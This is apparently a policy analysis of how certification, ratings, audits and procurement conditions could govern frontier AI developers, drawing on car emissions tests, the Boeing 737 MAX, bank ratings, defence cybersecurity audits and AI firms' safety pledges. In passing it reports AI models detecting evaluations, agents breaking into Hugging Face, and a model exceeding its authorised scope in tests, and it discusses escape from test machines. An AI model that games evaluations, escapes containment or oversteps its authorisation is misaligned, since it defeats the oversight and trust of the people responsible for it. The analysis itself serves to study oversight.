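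A pass-fail label therefore encourages developers just below the threshold to improve, but it can also lead those above it to lower their standards. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde lists crowding out high quality as a possible effect of a single threshold in markets where firms have some power over prices. Frontier AI developers probably have such power because there are few of them. A label can still be worth having, since Houde found in an early version of the study that Energy Star performed surprisingly well on economic efficiency in simulations of the refrigerator market.

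For years Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency labelling programme, accepted many manufacturers' own claims that their products qualified. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, submitted 20 invented products under false company names and obtained the label for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require testing by accredited laboratories and certification by outside bodies. An AI buyer that accepts a bidder's own statement of compliance could make the same mistake, although a frontier developer would be harder to fake than a household product.

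### Emissions tests that carmakers could predict

European rules limit the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries also tax cars by their emissions. For years, officials measured these emissions with a laboratory test that used a published driving pattern. Carmakers could lower a test car's result by removing optional equipment or fitting tyres that roll easily, without improving the cars they sold.

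The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars' emissions on the road exceeded their official figures by about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015. At those rates, a 50-gram fall in a car's official figure, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015, would have meant a fall of only about 15 grams on the road, from about 185 to 170.

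Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used fuel records from Dutch drivers to measure the gap between cars' official and actual fuel consumption, and found that it widened sharply once policy began to depend on the official test. Buyers received worse information and spent more on fuel than they expected. But gaming the test cost carmakers less than building cleaner engines, and they passed some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained on balance, even those who believed the official figures, while people harmed by the extra emissions lost.

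This suggests that buyers may not police safety tests. If a developer saved money by tuning one test machine to pass a containment test, the department in the example might get a cheaper model and have no complaint.

The gap grew because carmakers knew the test in advance and had a great deal to gain from cutting their measured emissions by a few grams. Both conditions could easily hold for AI evaluations. European regulators introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their own fuel use on the road. Volkswagen's diesel fraud similarly came to light after researchers fitted cars with measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. The cars' software had detected the laboratory test, and AI models sometimes detect evaluations too. Logs from ordinary use would give an AI authority the same kind of check, but only on behaviour that happens often, as car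 emissions do, and a model might attempt to escape only once in a million runs.

### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

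In September 2020, after an inquiry, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had kept crucial information from the FAA, including a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, while FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test and did not report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

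Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement for pilots moving to the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed that training. Drawing attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require it. Boeing gave MCAS more power late in the design, and some FAA officials who assessed the aircraft didn't know about the change. AI evaluations can also go out of date when a developer changes a model after testing.

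The inquiry also faulted the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own specialists on some safety questions after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix to MCAS. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. An authority that can withdraw a licence may therefore hesitate to do so when an important product is already in use.

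The inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX can't show that delegation generally causes accidents, because it examined one aircraft that had gone wrong. A panel appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall and should keep delegation. American airliners certified under the same system had an excellent safety record. But that record also made the MAX's problems easy to miss, since the aircraft flew for well over a year before the first crash.

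An AI authority as short of staff as CAISI would be tempted to delegate too, especially on containment, which depends on details of the developer's network. Congress changed the aviation rules in December 2020 to give the FAA more control over which company employees act for it and to forbid companies from interfering with those employees' work. An AI authority that used a developer's employees would need at least those protections, and should send its own staff to try the test machines.

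### Bank ratings after entry

Banks need a licence to open, but American regulators keep rating them afterwards. Under the CAMELS system, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall rating on the same scale, using judgement rather than an average and giving special weight to management. Strong capital can therefore make up for weak earnings, but examiners need not let it make up for managers who ignore serious risks.

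Regulators keep banks' ratings confidential, so the rewards for a good rating come from regulators rather than customers. A well-rated bank generally pays less for deposit insurance and gets faster decisions on applications to expand, and a small one may also be examined less often. A banking group that wants to enter businesses such as insurance underwriting needs its banks to have good ratings, both overall and for management. If a rating falls to 3, the group may have to correct the problem before it can start new activities or make certain acquisitions. Banks rated 4 or 5 face much closer supervision and may have to stop some business.

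A licence for AI developers could work the same way. A developer that met the minimum could release ordinary models. One with a better record on containment could also run more powerful agents internally, or have its updates reviewed more quickly. It would lose those permissions if its rating fell, long before the authority had grounds to revoke its licence. This would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that the FAA faced, and would reward developers for exceeding the minimum even if their customers didn't care whether they did.

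However, the ratings depend on who gives them. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting under the same rules. Because the law fixes the rotation, the researchers could compare the two groups' ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient, banks were more likely to fail. The researchers attributed the difference partly to state officials' concern for the local economy, and found little sign that these officials were hoping for jobs at the banks. An AI authority might be lenient for a similar reason if its government saw a developer as vital to the national economy.

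A rating can also change too late. Silicon Valley Bank grew very quickly and had good ratings until the summer of 2022, when examiners lowered its management rating. It failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had been slow to make the bank correct them.

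Bank examiners grade more than 4,000 institutions and have records of hundreds of failures, so they can learn which weaknesses lead to failure. An AI authority with six developers and no catastrophe to study would have to base its ratings on causes of failure that engineers already understand, such as open network routes and unanswered alarms. It would also have to decide whether to keep the ratings secret. Secrecy can prevent a run on a bank, but AI developers don't have depositors who might all withdraw their money in a day. If the ratings were secret, the department in the example couldn't use them to choose a supplier, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a favoured company had received a better rating than it deserved.

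## Evidence from safety, security and environmental criteria in procurement

Public buyers have also tried to change what suppliers do on their own premises. American defence cybersecurity is the nearest parallel to AI safety, because the Defense Department needs its suppliers to secure computers that it doesn't own and rarely sees. The department has tried self-attestation, points-based scoring and outside audits, and it suspended the audit requirement in July 2026.

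### From a signature to a score

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many hold sensitive but unclassified information such as engineering drawings. Since 2016 the department has required those companies to apply 110 security controls, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At first a company only had to declare that it complied. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found many controls missing, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, 2024). The sample was too small to show how common such failings were, but it did show that a company's declaration was weak evidence of compliance.

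From November 2020, the department required contractors holding this information to rate themselves against the 110 controls and post the score in a government database before they could win new work. Officials treated a company's own score as low-confidence evidence. Confidence rose to medium if they had reviewed the company's security plan and interviewed the company, and to high if they had checked on site. No minimum score applied, so a contractor with a poor score could still bid.

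Some of the scores were badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021, but a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142 the next year. According to the Justice Department, the company corrected its entry only in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

The department had meanwhile created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance before awarding contracts. Its first plan would have required audits of about 221,000 suppliers. After suppliers objected, the department cut the number to about 78,000, Schoemaker reports. Under the revised programme, Level 1 companies handle only routine contract information and assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 controls and requires an outside audit for the more sensitive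 contracts. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for critical programmes, and government assessors check compliance.

### How the points and the threshold fit together

A company starts a CMMC Level 2 assessment with 110 points and loses points for each missing control. The federal rule, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, sets the deduction at five points if the missing control could let attackers significantly exploit the network or extract protected information, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect.

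| Points lost if the control is missing | Number of controls | Can the gap stay open after a conditional pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | No |
| 3 | 14 | No |
| 5, or 3 if partly in place | 2 (multi-factor login and encryption) | Only encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation |
| 1 | 51 | Yes for 46, no for 5 |
| No points | 1 (the written security plan) | No; without it, assessors cannot complete the assessment |

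A company with a security plan and nothing else would score minus 203. Full certification requires every control. A company that reaches 88 points, 80 per cent of the total, can get a conditional pass and win contracts while it finishes the work, but CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation, limits which controls can be unfinished. A company missing one five-point control has 105 points and fails, while a company missing 22 one-point controls has 88 and can pass. Points earned elsewhere can therefore make up for minor gaps only, and the serious controls are pass-fail thresholds.

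Five of the one-point controls can't stay open either. Three govern physical access to the premises, one what the company posts publicly, and one connections to outside computer systems. They are among the basic requirements that apply even at Level 1, so the drafters made them mandatory despite their low point value. A buyer could treat an AI developer's containment the same way, giving points for how thoroughly the company tests its isolation but refusing any bidder whose containment has an open route to the internet.

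Companies with a conditional pass have 180 days to close their gaps and pass a second assessment of only the controls they missed. If they don't, the pass expires and they can't win further contracts that require it. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) also requires a yearly affirmation of compliance and a new assessment every three years. If government assessors find that a company doesn't comply, their finding overrides its existing status. A 180-day grace period would suit an AI developer with an unfinished policy document, but not one with an open route out of its test machines, since a model could use that route during that time.

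### What the audits cost and how many companies passed

Schoemaker cites department estimates of about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside certification, excluding the cost of the controls themselves. Contractors report far higher costs. The head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for audit preparation, the assessor's fee and the necessary fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) gives a Small Business Administration figure of nearly $600,000 for individual companies.

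Much of the difference is probably the cost of security work that contracts had required for years. A company that already had the controls would mostly be paying for documents and the audit, so some complaints about cost are also evidence that self-attestation had failed. But the department also raised costs by marking documents inconsistently. Witnesses at the hearing said suppliers end up securing whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection.

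Few companies had been audited by the summer of 2026. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports 896 final and 36 conditional certifications as of February. By July the total had reached 1,717, including 279 from the previous month, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026). That is about 1.5 per cent of the estimated 118,000 companies that will need certification. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, took that estimate from a briefing by the programme's accreditation body.

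CyberSheath blamed a shortage of assessors, since only 88 firms were authorized to carry out the audits. To certify 118,000 companies in three years, each firm would have to complete about 450 audits a year. Summit 7 denies that there is a shortage and says that contractors aren't ready. Both explanations could be right, because assessors can have free time when few companies apply, even if there are far too few assessors to audit every company. Both CyberSheath and Summit 7 also have an interest in contractors buying help.

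By July 2025, 269 of the 277 companies that had finished an audit had passed, according to ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). Companies tend to book an audit only when they expect to pass, so the 97 per cent pass rate is weak evidence of how other contractors would do. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, but the high pass rate doesn't prove that the audits were lenient. The department's inspector general had doubts about how it authorised those assessors. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports ten recommendations, including a check that each assessment firm has met all 12 requirements before it starts work.

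### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the next phase of the programme, which was due to make outside audits a condition of more contracts four months later. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said compliance costs and a shortage of assessors were making small businesses "opt out" of defence contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme, yet the suspension in effect waived outside audits for every contractor.

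SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department asked industry for advice and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause. The responses came from the contractors who bear the costs, so the majority is unsurprising. Davies made the better criticism that the programme relied too much on checks at a single point in time. An audit every three years reveals little about a network that changes weekly, and an AI developer's test systems probably change even faster. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. Contracting officers still can't require the outside audits.

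The 110 controls remain compulsory, so contractors again score themselves, but the new database entry is stricter than the old one. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) explains that contractors must mark each control as met or not met, and that the system rejects any total below 88 and any submission with a five-point control still open. A contractor with an open five-point control must therefore fix it, stop bidding for this work or falsely report it as met.

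MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2 per cent of contractors surveyed by Redspin, a company that audits them, either already had a Level 2 certification or were continuing towards one, while 21.9 per cent had delayed or slowed down. Companies that answer an auditor's survey may be keener on audits than other contractors. Some may also have continued because their customers still required certification. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors, the companies that hold contracts directly with the department, said they were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers.

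### Liability for a false score

The main deterrent to lying is the False Claims Act. It lets the US government recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This gives the people most likely to know about a false score a strong reason to report it.

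The government can bring a False Claims Act case over a contractor's security failings without a breach. ILC Dover and a related aerospace company agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over claims they had submitted between 2018 and 2024. The Justice Department alleged missing controls, missing security plans and inaccurate assessments, but Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the department identified no cyberattack or loss of data.

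Suppose a contractor could save $600,000 on a $2 million contract by falsely reporting that it had met a control. If a court treated the whole contract as the government's loss, the company would owe $6 million, so lying would be profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 10 per cent. A court might put the loss much lower, since the government did receive the goods. Liability also comes late. The ILC settlement came nearly nine years after the first disputed claims, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models.

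The law works best on precise statements. If the department in the example required bidders to certify that their test machines had no route to the internet, a developer that signed knowing this was false could face liability before any model escaped. Developers might respond by making their claims as vague as buyers will accept, so the buyer has to write the statement that developers sign.

### Why injury rates cannot rank contractors

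Construction clients often screen contractors by past results instead of by their controls. The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate, which counts injuries that need more than first aid:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Some clients refuse any contractor whose rate exceeds a fixed number, and others give more points for a lower rate. Many also compare a contractor's insurance claims with those of similar companies.

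*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) analysed 17 years of injury records. It attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in total recordable incident rates (TRIR) to chance, and found that a company needed more than 100 months of data before its past rate could predict its future rate with reasonable power. Clients usually look at one to three years of data. The paper also found no association between recordable injuries and deaths.

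To see why, suppose two small contractors each employ 50 people and have true rates of 1.0 and 2.0 injuries per 100 workers a year. The safer contractor would average half an injury a year and the other would average one. If injuries occur independently, the two record the same number in about 35 per cent of years, and the more dangerous contractor records fewer in another 18 per cent. So in more than half of years, a client choosing by last year's rate would have no reason to prefer the safer contractor.

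Severe AI incidents are much rarer than building-site injuries. Suppose one developer averages a severe incident every ten years and another averages three in ten years. In any one year, there is a 67 per cent chance that neither has one, and only a 24 per cent chance that the worse developer has more. For two developers with yearly rates r₁ and r₂, the record needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

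T ≈ 7.8(r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)²

With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, T is about 78 years. Adding more developers wouldn't help rank these two, and a longer record would mostly cover models and staff the companies no longer have.

Counting minor events gives more data, but the count depends on how fully companies report them. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared construction companies' official injury logs with medical claims from the same projects. Companies with a poor safety climate left about 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent for companies with a good one. A client that rewarded low injury rates would have favoured the companies that underreported the most. An AI buyer that deducted points for each reported containment failure would likewise favour developers that underreported.

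Hallowell's research group has since proposed checking the share of high-energy hazards, such as falls from height or live cables, that have a working control. An inspector can measure this share without waiting for an injury. The equivalent at an AI developer is the share of routes out of the test network that have a working block. This is much more informative than a record of several years without an escape.

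### A price discount for managing emissions

The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder expresses points as amounts of money. ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, introduced it in 2009, and an independent foundation now runs it. For most of its history the ladder had five levels. The lower ones cover a company's own energy use and emissions, and the higher ones extend to its supply chain. An independent certifier audits the company every year.

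When certified companies bid, the buyer subtracts a notional discount from their prices before comparing them. Suppose the discount is 1 per cent for each level. A level-five company's bid of €10 million then counts as €9.5 million and beats a level-one company's bid of €9.7 million, which counts as about €9.6 million. The buyer still pays the winner the full €10 million, which is €300,000 more than the lower bid. A company can use the same certificate in every tender that recognises the ladder, so one investment can earn the discount repeatedly.

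The evidence on emissions is moderately encouraging. The foundation says that certified companies cut their emissions about twice as fast as the average Dutch company, but companies that expected to do well may have been more likely to join. Rietbergen and Blok (2013) estimated that emissions would fall by roughly 1 per cent a year if certified companies met their targets. The companies set those targets themselves, and Rietbergen and colleagues later concluded that this process did not necessarily produce the most ambitious ones. The ladder mainly rewards a company for measuring its emissions, setting a target and making progress. A discount for AI developers with a certified safety framework could have the same weakness, since a developer could earn it by meeting modest commitments it had set for itself.

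Results in Sweden were weaker. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2016), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, examined public contracts for cleaning services and found that green criteria had at most a weak effect on suppliers' behaviour. They argue that a requirement helps the environment only if companies that would not otherwise have met it choose to adapt. Suppose four of ten cleaning companies already use approved products, and public contracts make up 30 per cent of the market. If the city requires those products, the four companies can take the public work while the other six keep cleaning private offices with the products they already use. Total pollution then hardly changes, even though every public contract meets the requirement.

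Public procurement rules can also influence private buyers. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared California cities that required green public buildings with similar cities that didn't. In the cities with the requirement, private developers adopted LEED, a certification for green buildings, more often, and local architects and builders invested more in learning how to meet it. Private clients could then hire them for their own projects. The study measured certifications and expertise, so it can't show how much energy the buildings saved.

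Government demand could similarly create a supply of qualified AI auditors for banks and hospitals to hire. The defence programme shows that a government can also easily discourage auditors. Assessors trained staff for a requirement that the department suspended four months before it was due to expand, so future auditors may want firmer assurances before investing.

### When suppliers comply and when they leave

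A supplier will generally comply if its profit on the business that depends on compliance exceeds the cost. Dutch rail and road agencies are major customers for the civil engineering companies that bid for their work, so those companies have a strong reason to get a certificate that helps them win more of it. Swedish cleaning companies had less reason to comply because they could find other customers. If the five-person defence contractor spread its $200,000 over a three-year certification and earned a 10 per cent margin, it would need about $670,000 of defence sales a year to break even, so a small machine shop might well switch to non-defence work.

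A frontier AI developer could pay for an audit much more easily. At the same margin, it would need only $10 million in sales to cover a $1 million audit. But it may care more about secrecy or its engineers' time, and it has many other customers. Schoemaker reports that US government contracts for AI came to $3.3 billion in 2022, out of more than $760 billion in total. Passing an audit would be worth more to a developer if it gave access to the whole federal market rather than a single department's business, and more still if large companies demanded the same audit. Prime contractors already add this kind of pressure in defence, where many are keeping a requirement that the government has suspended.

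The number of suppliers also affects verification. The defence programme struggled partly because it had to check tens of thousands of companies, most of them small. An AI authority would have only half a dozen frontier developers to inspect, so it would need assessors with rare skills, but not thousands of them. Each refusal would matter more, however. If one of the department's two bidders declined to let auditors examine its test machines, the department would have to drop its condition or negotiate with the other bidder, which would then have no competitor.

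## How AI developers have responded so far

No frontier AI licence has run long enough for anyone to study its effects, so the evidence on how developers respond is observational and comes from a few companies. These companies have faced published grades, thresholds they set for themselves, one very large buyer's terms, and new laws. Several of these pressures arrived together. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, less than two months after California's law on frontier AI took effect. Researchers could measure the effect of restaurant grades in Los Angeles by comparing it with Orange County, which had none, but there is no similar comparison for the leading AI developers because the same events affected nearly all of them.

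### Grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. In the first, Anthropic received the highest grade of six companies, a C, and the other five received a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026, Anthropic had a C+ and Meta had a D+.

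Of the eight developers in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, seven scored lower in July, and the average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. This suggests that the grades are not driving improvement, but the two editions differed in their indicators and reviewers, and the reviewers may also have expected more of companies whose models had become more dangerous.

Meta was the exception, rising from 1.10 to 1.32. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a written framework that gives more detail on how the company identifies risks, and with bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. Meta had failed the first edition and may well have wanted a better grade, but legal deadlines were also approaching when it revised its framework, and four of its rivals were revising theirs at the same time. Meta also answered the institute's latest questionnaire,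 whereas xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, did not.

Answering the questionnaire is the developer response most plausibly due to the index itself. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five took part again in 2026. Answering takes little effort and helps outsiders, but it doesn't make a model safer.

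*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that public ratings can also change practices through a company's reputation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Evidence of this effect would require a company to fix a problem soon after receiving a poor mark for it, with no law or accident that could also explain the change. One case in 2026 comes close. In July, the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use rather than after. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model where that work did not meet strengthened controls. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two events, which explains the pause much better than the advice does.

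### Pledges to pause

A developer's own threshold has force only if the company will stop when it can't meet the conditions. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had both. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

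Anthropic made the clearest change when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on disclosure, through published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

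There is a serious argument for pledging to pause only when a developer has a significant lead. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful companies will soon have the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company has the most to lose by stopping. If every developer adopted this condition, only a company well ahead of all the others would ever have to stop, so nobody would have to in a close race.

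OpenAI's older provision on rivals, in the version of its framework that METR reviewed, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and would announce any such change. Even with those conditions, one careless release could lead several other companies to loosen their requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards can weaken collectively when developers measure risk relative to their competitors.

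The calls for restraint that followed in 2026 had similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

Competition is the obvious explanation for these changes. If it is right, a threshold enforced only by the company that set it will probably be weakest when rivals are close. Developers may also have learned that they couldn't measure some thresholds well enough to act on them.

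The index's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse its rewrite, but the company's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66. Because the institute averages six domains, even losing a full letter grade on safety frameworks would lower that score by only 0.17. After February, a buyer that required a firm pledge to pause would have had to exclude Anthropic, while a buyer that used the overall score would have seen almost no change.

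### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI did hold back two models later in the year. According to METR, OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create a new kind of severe threat, needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

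Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The restriction on GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence so far that a threshold a developer sets for itself can change a product. OpenAI applied its own label and held back something customers would have paid for. But it might have imposed the restriction even without the framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, another attack by one of its models would have been very damaging. OpenAI had also seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to switch off two models in June, which gave it good reason to restrict a cyber model before officials did.

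The framework explains the second decision less well, because the reported problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior rather than its capabilities. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, since the company could keep selling its predecessor. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their internal safety advisory group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed, so the same test result might lead to a different decision when a rival is ahead.

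### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic and the department later had a dispute over the terms of use.

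In January 2026 the department asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). It refused to allow fully autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It refused to allow mass domestic surveillance because it considered that a violation of Americans' fundamental rights.

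The department replied that it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. So the dispute was more about whether a supplier could write limits into the contract than about what the military would do. Trump said the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights.

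Another dispute may have made things worse. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, took an enquiry from Anthropic as disapproval of the use of Anthropic's model in a military raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising any concerns about specific operations.

On 26 February Amodei said that his company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, and that the department's latest wording made almost no progress on the two exceptions, according to PBS's *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026). The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and said no military contractor could do any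 business with it. He signed the formal determination four days later.

GSA then removed Anthropic from its schedule and USAi.gov, the government's shared AI platform. ExecutiveGov reported that GSA also ended the company's OneGov agreement, which had made Anthropic's models available to all three branches of government. The draft clause GSA published that month would have required the same "any lawful purpose" terms from other AI suppliers.

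### Two designations, two courts

The department had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations separately on 9 March.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation while the case ran |
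| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Department may not enforce it | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

After the March ruling, GSA put Anthropic back on the schedule and on USAi.gov. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, struck down the first designation, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She held that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes the decision's point that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after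 the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

The appeals court considered the narrower question of whether the department's concern was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable whatever Anthropic's motives were. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malice.

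Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This part of the majority's reasoning would cover almost any AI supplier, because every developer trains its models and most update them.

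The case was still open in late November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other models by October.

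The department has also expanded its explanation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be far wider than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. If Michael is right, the department had a stronger practical reason to look for another supplier.

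### How Anthropic and its rivals reacted

Anthropic did not give up the two exceptions, at least in public. The contract was small for a company of its size: the full $200 million, even if earned in a single year, would have been 1.4 per cent of the $14 billion in annual revenue it was reporting in February, and by May its annual revenue had passed $47 billion. The ban on contractors threatened more of its sales, but the court in California blocked it. The refusal also won the company customers, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the designation. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given way.

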